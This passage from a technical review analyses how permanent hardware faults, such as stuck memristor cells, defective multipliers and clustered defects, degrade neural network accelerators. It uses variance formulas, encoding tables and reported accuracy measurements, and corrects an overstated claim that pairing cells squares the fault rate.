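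These defects often affect the high-order bits of the running sum and make the outputs far too large, so they don't act as open faults. Four defective units out of 65,536 cut a speech network's accuracy from 74% to 40%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a bypass path to every unit. Once a factory test has located the defective units, the chip routes the running sum around them, so their products are missing from the sum, as if their weights were zero. Loading a zero weight into a defective unit would not have the same effect, because the sum would still pass through the faulty circuits. The bypass paths increase the chip area by about 9%.

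Switching off every column of the grid that contains a defective unit would avoid the bypass circuits, but it would waste too much of the chip. If 1% of the units are defective, 92% of the columns contain at least one defective unit.

The bypass replaces an unpredictable error with a known open fault, but the designer first has to know where the defects are. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) relies on a built-in self-test that detects and locates all permanent stuck-at faults. According to the paper, removing the affected weights reduces the network's capacity, particularly in small networks where every weight is important.

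Analog designers use a similar method on whole columns. In *Synapse-Neuron-Aware Training Scheme of Defect-Tolerant Neural Networks with Defective Memristor Crossbars*, An, Oh and colleagues (2022) switched off the columns with the most defective cells by turning down their amplifiers. They switched off 50 of the 310 columns in a simulated network with 10% defective cells. Each column feeds one unit, so this converts many stuck-cell faults into 50 node faults.

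### How many cells are stuck

Measurements on experimental resistive arrays often show that about a tenth of the cells are stuck. In *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks* (2022), Joksas, Wang and colleagues classified 10.1% of 8,192 tantalum/hafnium-oxide cells as stuck. *Partial-Gated Memristor Crossbar for Fast and Power-Efficient Defect-Tolerant Training* cites an earlier measurement of 11% among 6,912 cells. An and colleagues cite a higher total, with about 10% stuck on and 4% stuck off.

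Failure rates can be much lower. In the 21-by-21 array of *Li-Well ZnO Memtransistors*, which uses a different kind of device, three of 441 devices (0.7%) failed. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 2%.

The rates also depend on what counts as stuck. Joksas and colleagues raised and lowered the conductance of each cell eleven times, and counted a cell as stuck if its conductance varied over less than half the typical range. These cells settled at many different conductances, and some still responded a little, so a stricter definition would give a lower rate.

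The open fault rate $p$ is lower than these totals because most stuck cells are stuck on. In An's figures, 29% of stuck cells are stuck off. *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping* (Yuan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses a ratio of 5.2 stuck-on cells to each stuck-off one, taken from the work on the 4-megabit chip, which gives a stuck-off share of 16%. If 10% of an array's cells were stuck, 1.6% to 2.9% of all its cells would be stuck off. This range may not apply to another chip, since *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) notes that the ratio varies greatly with the material, the fabrication process and the programming method.

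### A stuck cell in a pair

When an analog chip stores a weight as a pair of conductances, $w = g^+ - g^-$, the effect of a stuck cell depends on which of the two it is and how the chip encodes the weight. Take conductances between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and a weight of 0.4. Many pairs of conductances have a difference of 0.4, and designers use at least three rules to choose among them:

- **One cell off.** The pair is (0.4, 0). Joksas and colleagues use this rule for conventionally trained networks because it consumes the least power.
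- **Symmetric.** Both cells are equally far from the middle of the range, so the pair is (0.7, 0.3).
- **One cell fully on.** The pair is (1, 0.6). Yuan and colleagues propose this rule for chips with many stuck-on cells.

The table shows what the weight of 0.4 becomes when one cell is stuck and the other keeps its programmed value.

| Encoding | $g^+$ stuck off | $g^-$ stuck off | $g^+$ stuck on | $g^-$ stuck on |
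|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell off | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Symmetric | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| One cell fully on | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the encoding keeps one cell of each pair off, a stuck-off cell causes a true open fault if it holds the weight and has no effect if it is the idle cell. Only one cell per nonzero weight can cause this fault, so the open fault rate equals the stuck-off rate per cell, not twice that rate. With the other two encodings, a stuck-off cell reverses the sign of the weight or makes it too large. When the encoding keeps one cell fully on, a stuck-on cell can cause an open fault.

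Stuck-on cells do the most damage when one cell of each pair is normally off. They can turn a small weight into the largest one in the column, or into a large weight of the wrong sign. In the memory cells that An and colleagues measured, one stuck-on cell contributes as much current as 100 cells that are off. A defective cell's conductance can even exceed the normal range. *STAR* (Khan, Han and Sengupta, 2026) models a stuck-on cell as having twice the largest conductance that the chip uses for weights, which would change the weight of 0.4 to 2 or −1.6.

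The ratio of stuck-on to stuck-off cells should influence the encoding because it affects which encoding gives the smallest average squared error. If both faults are equally common, a single stuck cell causes an average squared error of 0.29 in the weight of 0.4 with the symmetric encoding, and 0.38 with one cell off or one cell fully on. At Yuan's ratio of 5.2 to 1, the average is 0.58 with one cell off but only 0.18 with one cell fully on.

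Weights of zero benefit most from a suitable encoding. The pair is (0, 0) with one cell off, so a stuck-off cell leaves it unchanged, and (1, 1) with one cell fully on, so a stuck-on cell leaves it unchanged. Yuan and colleagues prune the network to create more such weights. With the conventional encoding, they estimate the rate of wrong weights as

$$P_{\text{off}}(1-R) + P_{\text{on}}$$

where $P_{\text{off}}$ and $P_{\text{on}}$ are the rates of stuck-off and stuck-on faults and $R$ is the pruned fraction. Pruning 60% of the weights therefore avoids 60% of the stuck-off errors but none of the stuck-on errors, which are more common. Switching to pairs with one cell fully on reverses the roles of the two faults, so pruning then avoids stuck-on errors instead.

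When a chip stores each weight in a single cell with an offset, a weight of zero sits in the middle of the conductance range. A stuck-off cell therefore changes its weight to −1 and a stuck-on cell changes it to 1, whatever the original value. Neither causes an open fault, which would set the weight to zero.

### Does pairing square the fault rate?

Trejo Pizzo argues that storing weights in pairs makes faults much rarer. If one cell is stuck, the controller can reprogram its partner to restore the intended difference. A weight is then lost only if both cells are stuck, which for a stuck-cell rate of $q$ has the probability

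$$p_{\text{weight}} \approx q^2$$

so 1% of stuck cells would mean only 0.01% of lost weights. The text does add that reprogramming works only "over the achievable range", but the formula ignores this limit.

The limit turns out to be severe. Suppose $g^+$ is stuck off. The weight is then $0 - g^-$, so the controller can reach any weight between −1 and 0 but no positive one. For an intended weight of 0.4, the best it can do is 0. A $g^-$ that is stuck on has the same effect, because $g^+ - 1$ is never positive. In both other cases, the controller can restore the weight exactly:

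| Stuck cell | Weights within reach | Best result for 0.4 | Best result for −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g^+$ off | −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| $g^-$ off | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $g^+$ on | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $g^-$ on | −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Let $q_0$ be the rate of stuck-off cells and $q_1$ the rate of stuck-on cells, with $q = q_0 + q_1$. A positive weight is lost if $g^+$ is stuck off and its partner works, if $g^-$ is stuck on and its partner works, or if both cells are stuck. Assuming that cells fail independently, the probability is

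$$q_0(1-q) + q_1(1-q) + q^2 = q$$

The result is the same for a negative weight. The sum leaves out the rare case in which two stuck cells give the intended weight. If 1% of cells are stuck, the chip therefore loses 1% of its nonzero weights, a hundred times as many as the formula gives.

The claim does hold for weights of zero. The controller can set the partner to the stuck cell's value, so the weight is wrong only if both cells are stuck, at different values. The claim is also more accurate if cells get stuck in the middle of their range, as some in Joksas's array did. With $g^+$ stuck at 0.5, the controller can reach every weight from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers 96% of the weights in the Gaussian distribution that Rasch and colleagues used to test their crossbar. If every stuck cell were at 0.5, about 0.09% of weights would be lost at a stuck-cell rate of 1%, still nine times the predicted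 figure.

The difference matters because the rest of Trejo Pizzo's design relies on replacing columns that contain lost weights with spare ones. In an array with 64 columns of 128 weights, about one column would contain a lost weight at the predicted rate of 0.01%. At a rate of 1%, about 46 would, so a few spare columns would not help much.

Reprogramming the partner makes the faults much milder. For a weight of 0.4, it reduces the average squared error caused by a single stuck cell to 0.08 when on and off faults are equally common. Almost all the weights that it can't restore end up at zero, so the open fault model describes a reprogrammed chip well, with $p$ close to $q$ for nonzero weights. But the controller has to find the stuck cells on every chip. Yuan and colleagues consider treating each chip individually impractical for mass-produced devices, and Khan and colleagues consider it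 impractical to keep locating new faults as a chip ages.

### Clustered defects

Isolated stuck cells plausibly fail independently, since the oxygen vacancies in each filament move at random. Faults are not independent when one defect affects many weights. On the 4-megabit chip, 鄭 and colleagues traced certain failure patterns to short circuits between neighbouring bit lines, the wires that connect whole columns of cells.

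A broken wire also damages many weights at once. If a row wire breaks at its input end, the input signal reaches none of the columns, which is a node fault. If it breaks halfway along, only the columns beyond the break lose the signal. A broken column wire can be worse in chips that use separate columns for $g^+$ and $g^-$. If one cell of each pair is off, losing the $g^+$ column sets all of a unit's positive weights to zero and leaves the negative ones intact, so the sum is no longer balanced.

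Damage during manufacturing can also affect a whole region. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (2024) simulates defective regions of several shapes, in which both cells of each pair are stuck. If both are stuck at the same value, whether on or off, their difference is zero and the connection is open. In the simulations, stuck-on and stuck-off regions accordingly had the same effect on accuracy. If the two cells are stuck at different values, every weight in the region takes the same wrong value, which is not an open fault. The 2025 study with stuck-off cells of 4.4 microsiemens uses regions shaped like circles, rings, rows, columns and checkerboards. The circles have radii from 10% to 40% of the array's width, so they would cover about 3% to 50% of the cells in a square array.

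Clustered open faults can cause a larger error than independent ones at the same fault rate. Suppose a unit sums ten inputs of 1, each with a weight of 0.1, and each connection is open with probability 0.1. If the faults are independent, the mean squared error of the sum is 0.019. If all ten connections share one wire that breaks with probability 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.1, about five times as large.

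In larger networks, even a weak dependence matters. If every pair of switches $\beta$ has a correlation of $\rho$, the number of open connections has the variance

$$Mp(1-p)\bigl(1+(M-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With 1,000 connections and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 11 times as large as for independent faults.

Bypassed multipliers make weight faults cluster in a regular pattern. A layer that connects 2,000 units to 2,000 others has 4 million weights, so the chip of Zhang and colleagues processes it in blocks of 256 by 256 weights. Each multiplier serves 49 to 64 of the layer's weights, and bypassing it removes them all. If each multiplier has a 1% chance of being defective, the layer loses 40,000 weights on average, with a standard deviation across chips of about 1,560. The standard deviation would be 200 if the weights failed independently.

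Convolutional networks also reuse weights, applying the same small set at every position of an image. Khan and colleagues point out that a single faulty cell therefore affects every position. In a layer that covers 32 by 32 positions, one stuck-off cell can remove 1,024 products from the calculation. The model still works with one switch per stored weight, but giving each of the 1,024 connections its own switch would badly underestimate the damage.

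Many simulations ignore clustering. *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication*, for example, spreads its defects uniformly over the array. Memory-repair research offers a more realistic approach. In *A Range Matching CAM for Hierarchical Defect Tolerance Technique in NRAM Structures* (2019), simulated arrays have about 7% random defects and another 1.6% in clusters. For a crossbar, a designer can do something similar by adding a switch for each row:

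$$\tilde w_{ij} = r_i\,\beta_{ij}\,w_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is 0 if row $i$ is lost and 1 otherwise. If rows fail with probability $p_r$, the total open fault rate is $1-(1-p_r)(1-p)$. A test that only counts open connections can't separate $p_r$ from $p$, so the designer also needs to know where on the array they are.

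## How the two faults change a network's output on average

Multiplicative noise and open faults both multiply each weight by a random factor, so the same calculation covers both, using only the mean and variance of the faulty weight. In a network that is linear in its weights, such as the RBF network, these determine the average squared error exactly. Multiplicative noise only scatters the output around its intended value, while open faults also shrink it on average.

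### From one weight to the output

When both faults are present, a weight $w$ becomes $\tilde w = (1+b)\beta w$. The relative error $b$ and the switch $\beta$ are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Since $b$ averages zero and $\beta$ averages $1-p$,

$$\langle \tilde w\rangle = \langle 1+b\rangle\langle\beta\rangle\, w = (1-p)\,w$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all faults. The variance also requires the average square. Because $\beta$ is either 0 or 1, $\beta^2$ equals $\beta$ and averages $1-p$ as well, while $(1+b)^2$ averages $1+\sigma^2$. So

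$$\langle \tilde w^2\rangle = (1-p)(1+\sigma^2)\,w^2$$

and subtracting the squared mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde w) = (1-p)(1+\sigma^2)w^2 - (1-p)^2w^2 = (1-p)(p+\sigma^2)\,w^2$$

The output of an RBF network is a sum of terms $w_j a_j(x)$, so the means of the terms add up. If the faults are independent, the variances do too:

$$\langle \tilde f(x)\rangle = (1-p)\,f(x), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\tilde f(x) = V\sum_j w_j^2\,a_j(x)^2, \qquad V = (1-p)(p+\sigma^2)$$

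The scatter depends on the squares of the individual terms, not on their sum. Suppose two active units with weights 10 and −9 produce an output of 1. The squares add to 181, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the output a standard deviation of 1.35, which is larger than the output itself. A single active unit of weight 1 would produce the same output with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### The faulty training error

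For one training example with target $y$, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance:

$$\bigl\langle (y-\tilde f)^2\bigr\rangle = \bigl(y-(1-p)f\bigr)^2 + V\sum_j w_j^2a_j^2$$

The first part comes from shrinkage and any error the intact network already makes, and the second comes from scatter. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units at each step. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the same two-part formula for linear regression with randomly removed inputs, although its $p$ is the probability of keeping an input.

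Averaging over all $N$ training examples gives the faulty training error. Wang and colleagues arrange it differently, in a form equivalent to

$$\bar E(w) = \frac{p}{N}\sum_i y_i^2 \;+\; (1-p)\,E(w) \;+\; (1-p)(p+\sigma^2)\sum_j g_j w_j^2 \;-\; \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

where $E(w)$ is the ordinary training error and $g_j$ is the mean of $a_j^2$ over the training inputs.

The four terms are easier to understand if one first imagines a single switch for the whole output. With probability $p$ the output is 0 and the squared error is $y^2$, which gives the first term. With probability $1-p$ the network is intact and makes its ordinary error, which gives the second. A single switch would also cause an output variance of $p(1-p)f^2$. The fourth term is negative because it subtracts this variance, not because faults improve the network. The third term adds the variance that the noise and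 the separate switches actually cause.

With $p=0$, the formula reduces to $E(w) + \sigma^2\sum_j g_jw_j^2$, which Sum derived for multiplicative noise alone. With $\sigma^2=0$, it becomes Sum's formula for independent node faults, which have the same effect as open faults in a network with one output.

The formula gives this average without simulation, using only the weights, the hidden units' signals and the fault-free network's outputs on the training data. A designer can also minimise it directly to choose better weights. The formula covers only the training data. For new data, Leung and Sum derived a separate estimate of the faulty network's prediction error, which requires no test set or simulated faults.

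### Spreading the output over ten units

The table returns to the earlier example of the single unit of weight 1 and the ten units of weight 0.1, where the target is 1 and every unit outputs 1. It gives the results for noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, an open fault rate of 10%, and both together.

| Fault | Mean output | Squared shrinkage | Variance, one unit | Variance, ten units | Mean squared error, one unit | Mean squared error, ten units |
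|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.109 | 0.0199 |

Spreading the output over ten units cuts the variance tenfold in every row but leaves the shrinkage unchanged, so the mean squared error from open faults falls only about fivefold.

With $M$ equal units, the mean squared error is $p^2 + V/M$, where the first term comes from shrinkage and the second from scatter. For open faults alone, the two terms are equal when $M = (1-p)/p$, which is nine units at an open fault rate of 10% and 99 units at 1%. Adding more units than that helps little, and the error never falls below $p^2$.

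Dividing the output by $1-p$ removes the average shrinkage but increases the variation around the average. With both faults present, this correction reduces the mean squared error from 0.0199 to 0.0122 for the ten-unit network, but raises it from 0.109 to 0.122 for the single unit. A dead unit still outputs 0 after the correction, and an intact one outputs 1.11 instead of 1. In the ten-unit network, about 35% of chips have no open connection, and the correction makes these less accurate too. The average error still falls because most of the other chips improve.

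The tenfold cut in variance requires independent faults. If every pair of fault factors has a correlation of $\rho$, the output variance becomes

$$V\Bigl[(1-\rho)\sum_j w_j^2a_j^2 + \rho\, f^2\Bigr]$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, ten units have a variance of $0.19V$ instead of $0.1V$, and adding more units cannot bring it below $0.1V$. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) finds a similar difference between correlated and uncorrelated noise in the signals between layers. The accumulation of uncorrelated noise depends on the mean square of the next layer's weights, while that of correlated additive noise depends on their mean, so positive and negative weights can cancel a shared error but not independent ones.

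### Open faults as multiplicative noise

Dividing the switch $\beta$ by its mean turns an open fault into a kind of multiplicative noise. The new factor is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-p} = 1+b'$$

where $b'$ is $-1$ if the connection is open and $p/(1-p)$ if it is intact. It averages zero, and its variance is

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An open fault with probability $p$ gives each weight the same mean and variance as multiplying it by $1-p$ and then applying multiplicative noise of variance $p/(1-p)$. If the weights also have independent multiplicative noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of each weight divided by its squared mean is $(p+\sigma^2)/(1-p)$.

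| Open fault rate | Relative error with the same variance | Comparable source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 2.65% | Rounding to the eight-bit format E4M3 |
| 1% | 10% | |
| 2.2% | 15% | Upper estimate for programming error in phase-change memory |
| 10% | 33% | |

Even rare open faults therefore scatter the output as much as common kinds of noise do. One open connection in about 1,400 scatters it as much as eight-bit floating-point rounding typically does, although rounding affects nearly every weight. At an open fault rate of 10%, the relative weight error that would produce the same scatter is more than 12 times the rounding error.

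The conversion is well known from dropout. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) gives the variance of the matching Gaussian noise as $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2021) applies the random factors to the weights themselves. For linear regression, the expected squared error depends only on the mean and variance of the factors, so two-valued and Gaussian factors with the same mean and variance give the same result.

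Srivastava and colleagues trained deep networks with two-valued and Gaussian factors, matched in mean and variance. The test error on handwritten digits was 1.08% with two-valued factors and 0.95% with Gaussian ones, and on small colour images it was 12.6% and 12.5%. The two kinds of noise therefore have similar effects as training methods, but the researchers tested the networks without faults, so the results don't show that a finished network would tolerate the two faults equally well.

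### Equal variances, different failures

A 1% open fault rate and 10% Gaussian noise have almost the same relative variance. In the single-unit network, the open fault reduces the output to 0 on 1% of chips, while the noise pushes it below half its intended value on only about one chip in three million. A manufacturer that looked only at the variance would therefore badly underestimate how many chips fail completely.

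The two faults affect the output more similarly when it is spread over more units, but the difference shrinks slowly. In the ten-unit network, the output falls to 0.85 or below on 0.43% of chips with open faults, compared with about one in a million with Gaussian noise. With 1,000 units of weight 0.001, the output is more than three standard deviations below its mean on about 0.3% of chips with open faults and 0.13% with noise. The difference shrinks because a sum of many independent random terms is approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, which Kingma and colleagues cite.

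The variance of each output can also be misleading in a classifier, which computes a score for every class and picks the highest. What matters there is the gap between two scores. Suppose ten hidden units feed two scores, with weights $u_j$ and $v_j$, and every unit puts out 1. The variance of the gap is

$$V\sum_j (u_j^2+v_j^2) \quad\text{or}\quad V\sum_j (u_j-v_j)^2$$

for independent weight faults and for node faults respectively. Each score on its own has the same variance in both cases. If the two weights of every unit are equal, node faults don't change the gap at all, because both scores fall together. If the weights are equal in size but opposite in sign, node faults give the gap twice the variance that independent weight faults do.

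Shrinkage may do less harm in a classifier than in a network that has to output an accurate number. If all the scores shrink by the same factor, the highest stays highest. This argument fails if the scores also include constants that don't shrink with the weights.

### A probabilistic definition of fault tolerance

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, define fault tolerance by how often large errors occur. A network is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-fault tolerant if

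$$\Pr(\Delta \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the network's loss (its error measure) due to faults. The probability covers both the choice of input and the fault pattern. Unlike the definition that Duddu and colleagues use, this one allows errors above $\varepsilon$, with a probability of up to $\delta$.

The definition resembles the worst-1% percentile that Qin and colleagues prefer, but Qin's percentile is computed from each chip's accuracy over a whole set of inputs, while El-Mhamdi's probability is taken over chips and inputs together. With $\delta = 0.01$, a factory could meet the definition if 1% of its chips failed on every input, or if every chip failed on 1% of inputs. These outcomes are very different for a customer, so a factory that sells chips with permanent faults should probably set separate limits for chips and inputs.

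The mean and variance are enough to guarantee some value of $\delta$. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance $v$ lies at least $t$ away from its mean with a probability of at most $v/t^2$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta}{(\varepsilon-\langle\Delta\rangle)^2}$$

for any $\varepsilon$ above the mean of $\Delta$. The table applies this to the running example with an open fault rate of 1%. For simplicity, $\Delta$ is the drop in the output instead of the increase in loss, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.15.

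| Equal units | Guaranteed $\delta$ | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 0.51% | $10^{-13}$ |

The guarantee holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance, so it is very conservative for sums of many small terms. A designer who relied on it would add far more redundancy than necessary.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues improve the guarantee by running several copies of the network and taking the median output. Once $\delta$ for a single copy is below 1/3, the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of copies. They add that averaging the copies requires exponentially more redundancy than taking the median.

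Whether the median or the average is more reliable depends on how severe a single failure is. With three copies of the single-unit network, the median drops by 0.15 or more with a probability of 0.03%, because at least two copies have to fail. The average drops that far with a probability of 3%, since one failed copy is enough. With three copies of the ten-unit network, the probability is 0.0055% for the median and 0.0012% for the average, which does better here because one open connection among 30 hardly changes the output.

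### Weights beneath nonlinear layers

The exact formulas so far hold only when the output is linear in the faulty weights. *Understanding Dropout* shows that when parts of a network are randomly switched off, averages can be computed exactly through linear units. Only the nonlinear units introduce approximation, because the average of a nonlinear function generally differs from the function's value at the average input.

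Open faults can raise a hidden unit's average output. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and −1 and two incoming signals of 1, it outputs 0 when intact. At an open fault rate of 10%, there is a 9% chance that only the negative connection is open, which makes the unit output 1. Its average output is therefore 0.09.

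Multiplicative noise also raises this unit's average output, because the unit cuts off the negative half of the scatter. With Gaussian noise of 33%, the average is 0.19. Open faults at a rate of 10%, after division by $1-p$, give every weight the same mean and variance as this noise, but the average output is only 0.10. The average output of a nonlinear unit therefore depends on the shape of the fault distribution as well as its mean and variance, so converting one fault into the other is no longer exact.

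A nonlinear output can also make the same scatter more or less harmful. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) analyses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum $z$ into a probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If noise gives $z$ a small variance $v$ without changing its mean, the average loss rises by approximately

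$$\tfrac12\,\pi(1-\pi)\,v$$

This is $0.125v$ at $\pi = 0.5$ and about $0.005v$ at $\pi = 0.99$, so the same scatter raises the loss about 25 times as much for an evenly split prediction as for a confident one. In linear regression with squared error, the increase doesn't depend on the prediction, and the quadratic formula is exact.

Depth complicates the average further, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Even if every unit is linear, ten layers with an open fault rate of 1% each reduce the average output to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of its intended value. A fault in an early layer also disturbs many later signals, so errors that were independent at first become correlated. In line with this, *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports lower accuracy when noise enters an earlier hidden layer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the assumptions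 behind one averaging method for logistic regression hold less well with each additional layer.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues approximate the effect of faults in a nonlinear network from its slopes, as Choi and Choi did for small weight errors. Suppose the units of one layer, with signals $a_1,\dots,a_n$, each fail independently with probability $p$. To first order, removing unit $i$ changes the output $y$ by its signal times the slope, so

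$$\langle\Delta\rangle \approx -p\sum_i a_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\Delta \approx p\sum_i\left(a_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is now the change in the output. If $y$ is linear in the signals, the slope is $w_i$, and both formulas agree with the exact results except for a factor of $1-p$ in the variance. Calculating them takes about as long as running the network once.

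To first order, the variances from faults in different layers add, and each is inversely proportional to the number of units in its layer. One narrow layer can therefore account for most of the total. If two layers are otherwise equally sensitive, splitting 110 units into layers of 100 and 10 causes about three times the variance of splitting them evenly.

Slopes are also useful for deciding which weights to protect. Qin and colleagues describe SWIM, a method that checks and corrects only the most important weights when programming an analog chip. It ranks weights by their estimated effect on the loss, because a weight's size alone often correlates poorly with the drop in accuracy.

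The first-order formulas are reliable only under fairly strict assumptions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume failure probabilities of at most about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ and at least about 100 units per layer. The weights must be reasonably balanced, so that a few units don't dominate. As a layer gets wider, neighbouring units must also compute increasingly similar functions, so that the network approaches a smooth, continuous limit. The output's first and second derivatives must stay bounded in that limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the approximation fails for ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

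They also give an example in which a first-order formula misses the whole error. Let the output be $(x-\alpha)^2$ and the intact signal $x=\alpha$. The output and its slope are then both zero, so the formula predicts no effect. If the signal fails with probability $p$ and becomes 0, the output becomes $\alpha^2$, so the average error is $p\alpha^2$. Adding unused units to the layer doesn't change this, because the output still depends on this one signal.

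Even when the assumptions hold, the leftover terms can be large. Their upper bounds are proportional to $r^2$ for the mean and $r^3$ for the variance, where $r = p+1/n$. At $p = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 100$, $r^3$ is about $10^{-6}$, as large as the typical variance, $p/n$. With 1,000 units, $r^3$ is only about 1% of $p/n$, so the theory is much more convincing for wide layers. It best fits chips with very few faults. If a tenth of the cells in a resistive array are stuck, as in several of the measured arrays, the open fault rate is well above the range the theory assumes.

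El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that calculating the average error of a nonlinear network with random unit failures is NP-hard. An efficient, exact method for the general case is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would imply that P equals NP. Their proof uses the problem of finding a subset of given integers that adds up to zero. They build a network that responds only if its inputs add up to zero. Each pattern of failures selects one subset of the integers as inputs, so the average response is above zero only if some subset adds up to zero.

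The proof also covers approximate answers, but only by multiplying the output by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units. It doesn't rule out estimating the average by simulation when the network's outputs are bounded. If an output always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over 10,000 random fault patterns estimates its mean with a standard error of at most 0.005, whatever the network's depth.

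## Measured effects on trained networks

Exact formulas don't cover most deep networks, so researchers damage a trained network, usually in simulation, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The losses vary widely. One small network stayed above 85% accuracy with a tenth of its memory cells stuck off, while a language model with seven billion weights could no longer write a sentence after researchers set one weight to zero.

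### Stuck cells and conductance errors together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons*, varied open faults and conductance errors in the same experiment. Their chip runs a spiking neural network, in which units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous signals, and stores each weight in a pair of resistive memory cells. The network has three layers and recognises 11 hand and arm gestures. It was trained in software, before any hardware faults were introduced, and in software it classified 97.71% of the test gestures correctly on average and 98.26% in the best training run.

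In the hardware experiment, accuracy was 93.06%, with 20 mistakes in 288 gestures instead of 5. Only the last layer ran on the physical chip. A simulation based on measurements supplied the other two layers, with 5.53% of their cells stuck off. The memory cells alone lowered accuracy by 3.43 points on average, and the imperfect neuron circuits alone lowered it by 3.19 points.

The designers then simulated other combinations of faults:

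| Stuck-off cells | Standard deviation of the conductance error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (their best earlier chip) | 6 µS | about 95.5% |
| 6% | up to 6 µS | above 93% |
| up to 10% | up to 6 µS | above 85% |

With an error of 6 µS, raising the stuck-off share from 0.2% to 6% therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 2.5 points. The last two rows give only lower limits, so they don't show how steeply accuracy falls between 6% and 10%.

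The conductance error in this simulation is additive because its standard deviation is the same for every cell. A 6 µS error is 4% of 150 µS, the highest programmed conductance, but 60% of 10 µS. The stuck-off cells have random conductances below 4 µS, so they are close to open circuits.

### Faults during training and faults afterwards

Khan and Sabuj (2026), in *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics*, compared faults present throughout training with the same faults added after training. Their simulated network has 784 inputs, one per image pixel, and 1,024 hidden units. A local rule trains the 802,816 weights between them by comparing the timing of pulses at the two ends of each connection, and gradient descent trains the output layer. The faults affect only the input-to-hidden weights, which range from 0 to 1. A cell stuck at its lowest conductance therefore has a weight of 0, which is exactly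 an open fault, and a cell stuck at its highest has a weight of 1.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, averaged over five training runs.

| Fault | Share of cells | Digits, fault during training | Digits, fault added afterwards | Clothing, fault during training | Clothing, fault added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
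| Stuck low | 5% | – | 80.8 | – | 72.9 |
| Stuck low | 10% | 94.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 | 61.3 |
| Stuck low | 20% | 94.0 | – | 85.0 | – |
| Stuck low | 30% | 86.1 | 35.0 | 80.3 | 38.0 |
| Stuck high | 5% | – | 10.4 | – | 14.3 |
| Stuck high | 10% | 89.9 | 9.9 | 79.9 | 12.8 |
| Stuck high | 20% | 89.3 | – | 79.1 | – |
| Stuck high | 30% | 89.0 | 10.7 | 79.0 | 11.0 |

Open faults in 10% of the cells lowered accuracy on digits by 0.3 points when they were present during training and by 30 points when they appeared afterwards. The difference is probably due in part to a rescaling step at the end of each pass through the training data, which moves the total of each hidden unit's cell states back towards a fixed target. When some cells are stuck at zero, this step strengthens the others and so counteracts the average shrinkage. The output layer can also learn to work with the damaged hidden units' outputs.

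Cells stuck high after training reduced the network to guessing, even at a fault rate of 5%. At that rate, each hidden unit has about 39 inputs stuck at a weight of 1. A unit fires once its accumulated input reaches 1, so a single pulse through one stuck cell can make it fire. A healthy cell in the middle of its range has a weight of only 0.023. If all 745 healthy cells of a hidden unit were at mid-range, their weights would total about 17, less than half the total for the stuck cells.

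Learning with stuck-high cells restores most of the accuracy, but Khan and Sabuj's network with 10% of its cells stuck high still reached only 89.9% on digits. A linear classifier they trained directly on the input pulses, with no hidden layer, reached 92.65%. With 20% of its cells stuck low, the network still outperformed the linear classifier.

A 14-point loss from 5% open faults is also more than one might expect from removing a twentieth of the connections. This may be because of how the network converts cell states into weights. A cell at 95% of its range has a weight of 0.31, about 13 times that of a cell at 50%. If a few such cells produce most of a unit's input, losing one changes that input far more than losing an average connection.

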